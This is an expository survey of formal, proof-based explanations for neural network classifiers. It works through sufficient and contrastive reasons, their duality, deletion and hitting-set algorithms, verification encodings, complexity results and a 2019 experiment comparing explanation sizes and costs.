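# Formal explanations of neural network decisions: size, faithfulness and cost

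## Background: classifiers, cubes and proofs about networks

A formal explanation of a classifier's decision names part of the input, or a region around it, and comes with a proof that the classifier returns the same decision for every input that shares that part or lies in that region. Suppose a neural network rates a patient as high risk for a heart attack. A formal explanation might be that the patient's age and cholesterol guarantee that rating, whatever the other measurements are.

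The idea comes from automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds programs for proving things. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed explanations of this kind for small neural networks and judged them by how few features they mention. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, defined interpretability as conciseness. Much of the field ranks explanations the same way. Features are easy to count, but it is far from obvious that the shortest explanation is also the most informative, or that it is worth the computation needed to find it.

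### Classifiers and the example network

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a finite number of classes. Each input consists of features, which are single variables such as a pixel's brightness or a patient's age. Each feature has a domain, which is the set of values it may take. The feature space is the set of all combinations of those values, including combinations that will never occur, such as a two-year-old with thirty years of employment. An instance is one point of the feature space together with the class that the classifier gives it. One of the networks studied in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) has 13 medical features and two classes, high and low risk of heart attack. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 features, one per pixel.

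Most formal work on neural networks deals with ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is called active if z is positive and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Reasoning about such a network is hard only because neurons can switch between active and inactive as the input changes. Once it is known which neurons are active, the rest is linear arithmetic.

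Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each ranging from 0 to 4, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

The score is h1 − 4·h2. The network predicts class 1 if the score is zero or more, and class 2 otherwise. The original network has two outputs, each the negative of the other, which gives the same classification. For the instance (1, 1, 3), h1 = ReLU(2 + 3) = 5 and h2 = ReLU(−1 + 1 − 3) = ReLU(−3) = 0, so the score is 5 and the network predicts class 1. For (0, 4, 0), h1 = 0 and h2 = 4, so the score is −16 and the network predicts class 2.

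A little algebra describes this network completely. The sum inside h1 is never negative on the domain, so h1 is always active. The neuron h2 becomes active only when x2 exceeds x1 + x3, and the score is then 2·x1 + x3 − 4·(x2 − x1 − x3), or 6·x1 + 5·x3 − 4·x2. When h2 is inactive, the score is 2·x1 + x3, which cannot be negative. The network therefore outputs class 2 exactly where 4·x2 > 6·x1 + 5·x3. High values of x1 and x3 favour class 1, and high values of x2 favour class 2. The decision boundary, the surface where the two classes meet, is a plane. Readers can use this formula to check any claim about the network by hand, though nobody has such a formula for a network of realistic size.

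### Cubes and coverage

A literal is a condition on a single feature, such as x3 = 3 or x1 ≥ 1. A cube is several literals joined by "and". Ignatiev and colleagues write the instance as a cube, which here is (x1 = 1) and (x2 = 1) and (x3 = 3). They look for an explanation by removing literals from it.

The term "cube" comes from geometry. With n yes/no features, the possible inputs are the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, and fixing k of the features leaves a smaller cube with 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ corners. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, describe the same object as a partial instance, which is an input with some entries left blank. Its completions are all the ways of filling in the blanks.

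With numerical features, a cube is an axis-aligned region of the feature space. All three literals above pick out a single point. Removing the condition on x2 gives a line segment from x2 = 0 to x2 = 4, and removing the condition on x1 as well gives a square slice at x3 = 3. Literals may also give ranges, and a cube of ranges is called a box. For example, (1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4) and (3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4) is a solid block. Removing a literal always enlarges the region, so a shorter explanation is a stronger claim, because the classifier's decision must stay the same over more inputs.

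Coverage is the share of the feature space, or of the data, that lies inside an explanation's region. The block just described takes up three quarters of the range of x1, all of x2 and a quarter of x3, so it covers 3/16 of the feature space, or about 19%. The line segment has no volume, so it covers none of the feature space, and Labbaf and colleagues consider this a weakness of explanations that fix features at exact values. Coverage of the data can differ from coverage of the feature space. If half the patients in a dataset are recorded as non-smokers, the single condition "non-smoker" covers half the data, however the feature is scaled.

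### Verification queries

A solver usually proves that the decision is constant on a region by searching for a counterexample. The verification query is whether the region contains an input that the network puts in another class. Any such input disproves the claim, and the solver proves the claim by showing that none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, treat the general form of the question, in which one set of linear conditions restricts the inputs and another restricts the outputs.

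General-purpose solvers can answer the query once someone has written the network as constraints. Two kinds of solver are common. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether a logical formula built from statements such as linear inequalities can be true. A MILP solver (for "mixed-integer linear programming") works with linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Weighted sums are linear already, so only the ReLU needs attention. In SMT it becomes an if-then-else. In MILP it becomes a switch variable a that is either 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, start from a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum z, and replace h = ReLU(z) by four inequalities:

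h ≥ z,  h ≥ 0,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

For h2 in the example, z = −x1 + x2 − x3 lies between −8 and 4, so the last two constraints are h2 ≤ 4·a and h2 ≤ z + 8·(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces h2 = z, and the neuron is active. Setting a = 0 forces h2 = 0, and h2 ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The neuron h1 needs no switch because it is active on the whole domain; Tjeng and colleagues call such a unit stably active. They found that a large fraction of neurons are stable when the region is small, which helped them verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

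The encoding, usually called "big-M", remains popular because it is simple, according to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026). But it needs finite bounds on every sum, and Sälzer and Lange point out that these are guaranteed only if every input has a bounded range. Ignatiev and colleagues avoided the bounds by using constraints of the form "if the switch is 0, then this inequality holds", which modern MILP solvers accept directly.

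The query also needs constraints for the region and the wrong class. For the slice x3 = 3, these are x3 = 3 and h1 − 4·h2 < 0. The constraints are satisfiable, for instance by (0, 4, 3), where h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and the score is −1, so x3 = 3 alone does not guarantee class 1. For the block (1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4) and (3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4), the sum inside h2 is at most −1 + 4 − 3 = 0, so h2 is zero throughout and the score is at least 5. The constraints are therefore unsatisfiable, which proves that every input in the block belongs to class 1.

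### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to answer such queries for neural networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes it as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive result, which never occurs with a complete verifier.

Incomplete verifiers are fast because they replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler one. The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which computes each neuron's lower and upper bounds from the bounds on its inputs. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Each of the two neurons can reach 1, but not for the same x. Interval arithmetic does not account for this and gives an upper bound of 2, so it cannot determine whether the output ever exceeds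 1.5.

Complete verifiers close the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron is off and the output is at most 1; if x is zero or less, the first is off and the same bound holds. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeats. Splitting n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the approach workable on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs by postponing splits until they were necessary.

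Under a time limit, a complete verifier also leaves queries open. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the main-track winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, produced 544 proofs, though it ran without a graphics processor. On six image classifiers trained specifically to be robust, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and on one of the six it ran out of time on 14% of queries.

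A property reported as "proved" may also fail to hold for the deployed network. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers, so an input very close to the decision boundary can be classified differently. Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The competition includes networks that encode logic puzzles whose answers the organisers already know, partly to catch such errors.

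### How hard the question is

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly. All known methods for solving NP-hard problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Σ2p-hard problems are generally believed to be harder still, because each candidate solution must pass a test over every possible input, and that test is itself a hard problem.

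The verification query is NP-hard, and a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues first argued this in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof, which for example did not guarantee a counterexample short enough to write down, and repaired them. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, which is consistent with the switches being the source of the difficulty. The further "for all" appears when someone asks for a short explanation instead of checking a given one. They might ask, for example, whether there is a set of at most five features such that the class stays the same for all values of the others.

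### Proofs compared with samples and scores

The best-known explanation methods do not use proofs. LIME perturbs the input, observes how the classifier responds and fits a simple linear model to the responses. SHAP gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output, and Anchors returns a rule, in effect a cube. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on Anchors, estimates by sampling how often inputs that satisfy the rule keep the original class. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the aim as finding the rule with the largest coverage among those whose rate of agreement exceeds a threshold with high probability. These methods need no access to the network's weights and work on networks too large for verifiers, but a sample can miss a rare exception. On the slice x3 = 3 of the example network, only one point in 768 belongs to class 2, so 500 random draws would miss the exceptions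 about half the time, and the rule "x3 = 3" would pass any ordinary threshold. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that a decision procedure can test whether an anchor really makes the other features irrelevant. When *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) ran such tests over the whole feature space, more than 99% of Anchors' explanations failed on two of the five datasets. For LIME, 75.6% of explanations were correct with no surplus features on a lending dataset, but only 0.1% were on another dataset. The test is severe on LIME, which is not designed to guarantee that its top-ranked features determine the decision. It is also severe on both methods because a counterexample may be an input that could not occur. Yu and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and Anchors can all look considerably more accurate once the check excludes impossible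 combinations of values.

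## Sufficient reasons: when part of an input settles the decision

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features do. To state this exactly, let v be the instance, vᵢ the value of its feature i, and N(x) the class that the network gives to an input x. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the decision N(v) if

for every x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then N(x) = N(v).

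Fixing the features in S defines a cube of inputs, and S is sufficient exactly when the network gives every input in that cube the same class. One verification query can therefore check whether S is sufficient.

A sufficient reason can include features it does not need. The set of all features is always sufficient, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature. Adding a feature to a sufficient reason also leaves it sufficient, because the cube only shrinks. Most authors therefore look for an irreducible sufficient reason, one that stops being sufficient if any single feature is removed. Every decision has at least one, which can be found by starting from the full set and dropping features until removing any other would make the set insufficient. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, point out that two instances that share a sufficient reason must get the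 same class.

### Three reasons of equal length

The example network puts (1, 1, 3) in class 1. Substituting the fixed values into its condition for class 2, 4·x2 > 6·x1 + 5·x3, tests every candidate:

| Features kept | Class 2 requires | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 4·x2 > 6 + 5·x3 | yes, at (1, 4, 0) |
| x2 = 1 | 4 > 6·x1 + 5·x3 | yes, at (0, 1, 0) |
| x3 = 3 | 4·x2 > 6·x1 + 15 | yes, at (0, 4, 3) |
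| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 4 > 6 + 5·x3 | no |
| x1 = 1, x3 = 3 | 4·x2 > 21 | no, 4·x2 is at most 16 |
| x2 = 1, x3 = 3 | 4 > 6·x1 + 15 | no |

Any two of the instance's three features are enough to settle the decision, but one alone is not, so the instance has three irreducible sufficient reasons. Each fixes two features and leaves the third free from 0 to 4, so neither length nor the size of the region gives a basis for choosing between them. If an algorithm returns only one reason, its traversal order determines which one.

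The same network assigns (0, 4, 0) to class 2. Raising x1 to 4, lowering x2 to 0, or raising x3 to 4 is enough on its own to move the input into class 1, so the only sufficient reason is the complete input.

### Prime implicants, abduction and a tangle of names

In the 1950s, W. V. Quine and E. J. McCluskey used prime implicants to simplify Boolean formulas. An implicant of a class is a cube on which every input belongs to that class, and it is prime if removing any literal would let in an input from another class. Prime implicants are defined for the classifier as a whole, so a given one need not hold for a particular input. In the example network, the cube x1 = 4 is a prime implicant of class 1 because 6·4 is greater than any possible value of 4·x2, but it does not explain the decision on (1, 1, 3), where x1 is 1. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021)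 defines an explanation of a decision as a prime implicant that is also true of the instance.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced such explanations, which they called "PI-explanations", in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Their classifiers compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. The researchers compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same answers, and then read the prime implicants off the diagram. One of their example classifiers decides university admissions. It admits an applicant with work experience, a good grade average, a passed entrance exam and no earlier application. Any of three combinations is enough for that decision: experience and grades; experience, exam and first application; or grades, exam and first application.

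Compiled diagrams can grow exponentially. Ignatiev and colleagues avoided them in 2018 by treating explanation as logical abduction, which searches for a set of hypotheses that is consistent with a background theory and, together with it, implies an observation. Here the theory is the network written as constraints, the hypotheses are the literals of the instance, and the observation is the predicted class. The instance satisfies all the hypotheses, so they are known to be true and any set of them is consistent with the theory. The task is then to find a small set that implies the class. The irreducible solutions are the prime implicants contained in the instance, a connection that Ignatiev and colleagues credit to Pierre Marquis's 1991 work. This method needs only a solver that can answer queries about the classifier, which is how it came to be applied to neural networks.

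Darwiche and Hirth renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons" in 2020, so the terms used in all three founding papers (PI-explanation, abductive explanation (AXp) and sufficient reason) refer to irreducible sets. Later papers use the terms more loosely. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) notes that some authors reserve "AXp" for irreducible sets and call the rest "weak". "Minimal sufficient reason" is used even less consistently. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use it for a reason with the fewest features, while *ExplAIner* (2026) lists it as a synonym for any irreducible reason. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, even give "PI-explanation" as a name for the smallest reason. Comparing explanation lengths across papers therefore requires checking their definitions first.

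### Contrastive sets

A set C of features is contrastive if changing the values of v only on features in C can change its class. A contrastive set helps explain why v did not get another class, whereas a sufficient reason explains why it got the class it did. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call irreducible contrastive sets "necessary reasons"; most other authors call them contrastive explanations, or CXps.

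At (1, 1, 3), no single feature is contrastive, because the values of the other two guarantee class 1. Every pair of features is contrastive, because changing both can move the input to class 2. Changing x1 and x2 can give (0, 4, 3), changing x1 and x3 can give (0, 1, 0), and changing x2 and x3 can give (1, 4, 0).

The definition requires only one such input, so changing the features in a contrastive set does not guarantee a different outcome. With x3 held at 3, almost all changes to x1 and x2 leave the class unchanged. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes a stricter notion that specifies both the new values and the features that must stay fixed to guarantee the change. In its example, a classifier with three binary features outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), which has output 0, {x2} is contrastive,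 but setting x2 to 1 guarantees output 1 only if x1 keeps its value.

### Why the two kinds of set determine each other

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the irreducible sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the irreducible contrastive sets, and vice versa. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions.

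1. A set S fails to be sufficient exactly when some input agrees with v on S and gets another class. Such an input differs from v only outside S, so it also shows that the complement of S is contrastive. Hence S is sufficient exactly when its complement is not contrastive.
2. Suppose S is sufficient and C is contrastive. If they had no feature in common, one could change the class by altering C while leaving all of S alone, which the guarantee rules out. So every sufficient reason meets every contrastive set.
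3. Suppose S meets every contrastive set. It does not meet its own complement, so the complement is not contrastive, and by step 1 S is sufficient.
4. Suppose C meets every sufficient reason. It does not meet its own complement, so the complement is not sufficient, and by step 1 C is contrastive.
5. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the sets that meet every contrastive set, and the contrastive sets are exactly those that meet every sufficient reason. Every contrastive set contains an irreducible one, so it is enough to meet the irreducible ones, and likewise for reasons. Keeping only the minimal sets on each side gives the theorem.

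In the example network, the irreducible contrastive sets are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. No single feature is in all three sets; x1, for example, is not in {x2, x3}. Any two features include at least one member of each set, so the three possible pairs are the three reasons in the table.

The two collections are the same in that example, which obscures the point of the theorem. Audemard and colleagues give an example where they differ, a decision tree that recognises Cattleya orchids from four yes/no traits. For a plant with all four traits, the irreducible contrastive sets are {x4}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. A hitting set must contain x4. It must also contain either x1, which is in both remaining sets, or both x2 and x3. The irreducible reasons are therefore {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}.

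The duality result comes from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis, in which a diagnosis must include at least one component from every group that cannot all be working. With more than two classes, the duality holds if a change to any other class counts, but Ignatiev and colleagues note that it does not hold for contrastive sets aimed at one particular class.

### How many reasons a decision can have

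The duality also shows why an input can have so many irreducible reasons. Suppose a network has 40 input features between 0 and 1, arranged in 20 pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ), and one hidden neuron per pair, ReLU(1 − aᵢ − bᵢ). It predicts class 1 if all these neurons output zero, and class 2 otherwise. When every feature is 1, the decision can change only if both features in some pair decrease, so the irreducible contrastive sets are the 20 pairs. An irreducible sufficient reason keeps exactly one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. They all have 20 features, so considering only the shortest reasons would not reduce the number.

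Other classifiers can also have many reasons for one decision. Audemard and colleagues proved that even a decision tree, usually considered the most readable classifier, can give one instance exponentially many shortest reasons. For one handwritten digit, they counted 482,185,073,664 irreducible reasons, some of which have little in common. The counts are lower on tables with fewer features. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every reason for every instance in six datasets, using ensembles of small decision trees, and found averages from 1.8 per decision on a lending dataset to 59.2 on a German credit dataset. Some of these reasons may be redundant. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring dependencies between features can produce a very large number of redundant reasons.

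A long list of sufficient reasons can have a short description. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason as all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the example network, it is equivalent to "at least two of x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3". For the paired network, it is equivalent to "at least one feature at 1 in each of the 20 pairs", which is in effect a list of the contrastive sets. How much shorter the description is depends on the classifier, since a decision can also have few sufficient reasons and exponentially many contrastive sets.

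### Features in every reason, in some, or in none

A single sufficient reason reveals little about the others. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan rule that accepts applicants who are over 20 and borrowing for education, or have a credit score above 700, or have more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, the sufficient reasons are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Someone shown only the first cannot tell whether the credit score mattered, although it would have been enough by itself.

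One remedy is to sort features by how they occur across all the irreducible reasons. Padded reasons have to be left out, because any feature can appear as padding. A feature is necessary if it occurs in every irreducible reason. By the duality, this is the same as being a contrastive set on its own, so changing that feature alone can change the class. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, point out that a single query decides this, because a feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient. No feature is necessary at (1, 1, 3), but all three are at (0, 4, 0). Even there, small changes do not alter the decision, since x1 has to rise from 0 to 8/3 before the class switches.

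Necessary features can show what a classifier relies on. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real "6", they found many pixels near the edge of the image that could each change the decision on their own. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use this defect. But necessity only covers changes to one feature at a time. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that answers yes if Z is true and X and Y are equal. When all three are true, each is necessary, yet switching both X and Y to false leaves the answer at yes, for a different reason.

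An irrelevant feature, at the other extreme, occurs in no irreducible reason and no irreducible contrastive set, so altering it never contributes to changing the decision. Irrelevance is specific to the input. One of Huang and colleagues' classifiers outputs 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, among other cases. There, x2 is irrelevant for the input (0, 1, 0, 0) but belongs to an irreducible reason for (1, 1, 0, 0). Biradar and colleagues cite findings that SHAP often gives positive scores to irrelevant features, which is a fair objection if a reader takes a positive score to mean that the feature helps guarantee the decision.

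Most of the difficulty comes from features that occur in some reasons but not all, and even detecting them can be hard. For monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class, Huang and colleagues show that testing whether a feature is necessary takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it occurs in at least one irreducible reason is NP-hard.

Biradar and colleagues score each feature using the reasons that contain it. Their simplest score counts these reasons, and another weights each reason by one divided by its length and adds the weights. In the admissions example, all four features occur in two of the three reasons, so their counts are equal. The weighted score is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 each for experience and grades, and 2/3 each for the exam and first application. In the example network, both scores are equal across the three features.

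Scores for single features also miss the joint effect of several features, which matters when some are legally protected. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter it, that is, if the protected features form a contrastive set. By the duality, this happens exactly when every sufficient reason contains at least one protected feature. In their example, a college admits applicants with good grades who also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich town. Sex and town are the protected features. Bob failed the exam but is male and from a rich town, so his reasons are {grades, sex} and {grades, town}. Neither protected feature is necessary, yet the decision is biased because changing both would reverse it. Lisa passed the exam and comes from a rich town, so her reasons are {grades, exam} and {grades, town}. Her admission is unbiased, but the second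 reason proves that the classifier will make a biased decision about someone else. An explanation that gave only {grades, exam} would be correct, irreducible and as short as the other, but it would not show that the classifier is biased.

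## Two meanings of "shortest": nothing to remove, and fewest features

A sufficient reason can be "shortest" in two senses. It can be irreducible, meaning no feature can be removed without making it insufficient, or it can be smallest, meaning no other sufficient reason for the decision has fewer features. Every smallest reason is irreducible, because if a feature could be removed, the rest would be a smaller sufficient reason. But an irreducible reason need not be smallest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats "smallest" as the strictly stronger requirement.

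The example network shows the difference if the instance is (4, 1, 3) instead of (1, 1, 3). The network still predicts class 1, and x1 = 4 guarantees that class on its own, so {x1} is sufficient. The values of x2 and x3 have not changed, so {x2, x3} is still an irreducible reason, but it is twice as long as {x1}. Deleting features from {x2, x3} cannot produce {x1}, because {x2, x3} does not contain x1.

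The gap can be far wider. Take n features between 0 and 1, and a network that predicts class 1 when

x1 + ReLU(x2 + … + xn − (n − 2)) ≥ 1.

If every feature is 1, then x1 alone guarantees class 1. The other n − 1 features together also guarantee it, and they form an irreducible reason because setting x1 and any one of them to 0 changes the class. With 784 features, an algorithm guaranteed only to find an irreducible reason could return 783 features when one is enough.

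Real classifiers are rarely that extreme, but an irreducible reason can still be longer than necessary. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) reports several cases in which a single prediction had more than 500,000 irreducible reasons. Only a small portion of these were smallest, and they were significantly shorter than the rest.

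### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues find an irreducible reason by dropping features from the full set one at a time:

1. Let S be the set of all features.
2. Take the next feature in the traversal order and ask the verifier whether S without it is still sufficient.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove the feature from S. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep the feature.
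4. After the last feature, return S.

Suppose the algorithm traverses the features of (4, 1, 3) in the order x1, x2, x3. It drops x1 because {x2, x3} is sufficient. It keeps x2 because fixing only x3 = 3 allows (0, 4, 3), which gets a different class. It keeps x3 because fixing only x2 = 1 allows (0, 1, 0), which also gets a different class. The result is {x2, x3}. In the order x3, x2, x1, the algorithm drops x3 and x2 but keeps x1, because the network does not give every input the same class. The result is {x1}. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with x1 give the longer reason and the other four give the shorter one.

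The algorithm needs only one pass over the features, because a feature that it could not drop early on never becomes droppable later. Adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, a property called monotonicity, so if S without x2 is insufficient, all subsets of S without x2 are too. Bassan and colleagues point out that monotonicity fails once the guarantee only has to hold with some probability, and simple deletion can then stop at a set from which features could still be removed.

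The algorithm makes exactly one query per feature. Bassan and Katz observe that each dropped feature enlarges the region the verifier has to search, so later queries tend to be slower. They rank the features with LIME and try dropping the least important ones first, hoping to keep few features. A poor ranking can make the reason longer but not incorrect, because the verifier still has to prove every deletion.

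### The hitting-set algorithm

To find a smallest reason, Ignatiev and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They propose very small sets and use each failure to rule out others. The method relies on the duality between the two kinds of set, by which every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive set. It maintains a list of contrastive sets, empty at first, and repeats three steps:

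1. Compute a smallest set h that shares a feature with every set on the list.
2. Ask the verifier whether h is sufficient. If it is, return h.
3. Otherwise take the verifier's counterexample, collect the features on which it differs from the instance, and add them to the list as a new contrastive set.

For (4, 1, 3), a run might go as follows:

| Proposed set h | Verifier's answer | Contrastive set added |
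|---|---|---|
| empty | counterexample (0, 4, 0) | {x1, x2, x3} |
| {x3} | counterexample (0, 4, 3) | {x1, x2} |
| {x2} | counterexample (0, 1, 0) | {x1, x3} |
| {x1} | proof | none; return {x1} |

The algorithm always returns a smallest sufficient reason. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each set on the list, and h is a smallest set that does so. No sufficient reason can therefore be smaller than h, and the search ends if h is itself sufficient. The search always ends eventually, because each new contrastive set shares no features with the h that failed, so the same h never comes up again.

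It may take a very long time to stop, though, because the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features, and step 1 is itself NP-hard. A counterexample that changes many features also rules out few sets. In the table, (0, 4, 0) differs from the instance in every feature, so it rules out only the empty set.

The two algorithms also produce different results if stopped early. The deletion algorithm always has a sufficient reason to return, though it may include surplus features. Until its last round, the hitting-set algorithm has only a proof that any explanation needs at least as many features as the current h.

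### Why fewest features is a harder demand

In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. Each query in the deletion algorithm is a verification query, which is in NP because a proposed counterexample is quick to check. The algorithm therefore finds an irreducible reason for a decision on n features with n calls to an NP oracle and almost no other computation.

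The corresponding question for smallest reasons is whether any set S of at most k features is sufficient, which adds a search over exponentially many sets. Barceló and colleagues define Σ2p as the class of problems that one can solve in NP with an NP oracle. The question is in this class because one can guess S and use the oracle to check it. They also proved that the question is as hard as any problem in Σ2p, even when all features are binary. They started from a problem that Christopher Umans had proved Σ2p-complete, which asks whether one can cut a given implicant of a logical formula down to at most k literals. They translated it to networks by building logic gates out of neurons. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x1 + … + xm − (m − 1)) is 1 only if all m inputs are 1.

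If an algorithm could always find a smallest reason with polynomially many NP-oracle calls, Σ2p would equal a class that most complexity theorists believe is smaller. So the difficulty probably isn't due to a weakness in the hitting-set algorithm.

The results vary by classifier. Törnblom and colleagues cite the entries for tree ensembles from earlier work, and the other entries come from Barceló and colleagues.

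| Classifier | Check one given reason | Find a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Tree ensemble | in coNP | Σ2p-hard |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ2p-hard |

Problems in coNP have quickly checkable evidence for "no" answers, whereas those in NP have it for "yes" answers. The row for decision trees shows that searching over sets can be hard even when checking each set is easy. For networks, the problem is hard even with a small, fixed number of layers, so keeping a network shallow does not avoid the difficulty. These are worst-case results, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis. They do not predict how long it will take to explain a particular image or patient record.

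### The experiment of 2019

Ignatiev and colleagues presented the first measurements of both kinds of reason for neural networks at a 2019 conference. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, then tried to explain the decision on every row of each dataset. They used a laptop and allowed 1,800 seconds in total for all the rows of a dataset. The table gives the average size of a reason and the average time per explanation with the MILP solver, which handled more datasets than the best SMT solver.

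| Dataset (features) | Irreducible: size | Smallest: size | Irreducible: seconds | Smallest: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| glass (9) | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| glass2 (9) | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| cleveland (13) | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
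| voting (16) | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| spect (22) | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| australian (14) | 8.79 | unfinished | 0.33 | unfinished |
| auto (25) | 19.99 | unfinished | 0.36 | unfinished |
| backache (32) | 19.28 | unfinished | 0.85 | unfinished |

The largest reduction was on hepatitis, about two features out of eleven, but it took 48 times as much computing time. On glass the reduction was a seventh of a feature. Voting had the largest proportional reduction: the smallest reasons were 24% shorter and took only about twice as long to compute. The average reduction across the nine finished datasets was 0.8 features. In all of them except voting and spect, some rows had no sufficient reason smaller than the complete input. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that "the overall advantage of minimum size explanations seems questionable".

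Their summary figures overstate the advantage of smallest reasons. Irreducible reasons kept an average of 60.5% of the features across all 12 datasets, while smallest reasons kept 52.6% across only the nine for which the computation finished. On those nine, irreducible reasons kept 58.2%, so the difference is 5.6 percentage points rather than 7.9. This difference also depends on the traversal order, because a different order would have changed the irreducible reasons but not the size of the smallest ones.

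Lengths are even harder to compare between classifiers. For one congressman's voting record, Shih and colleagues found that the smallest reasons for a Bayesian network classifier's decision had nine features. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same dataset and got irreducible reasons of three to five features for the same record. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better. Another possibility is that these networks used only a few of the votes. In either case, the difference in length comes from the classifiers, not from the method of explanation.

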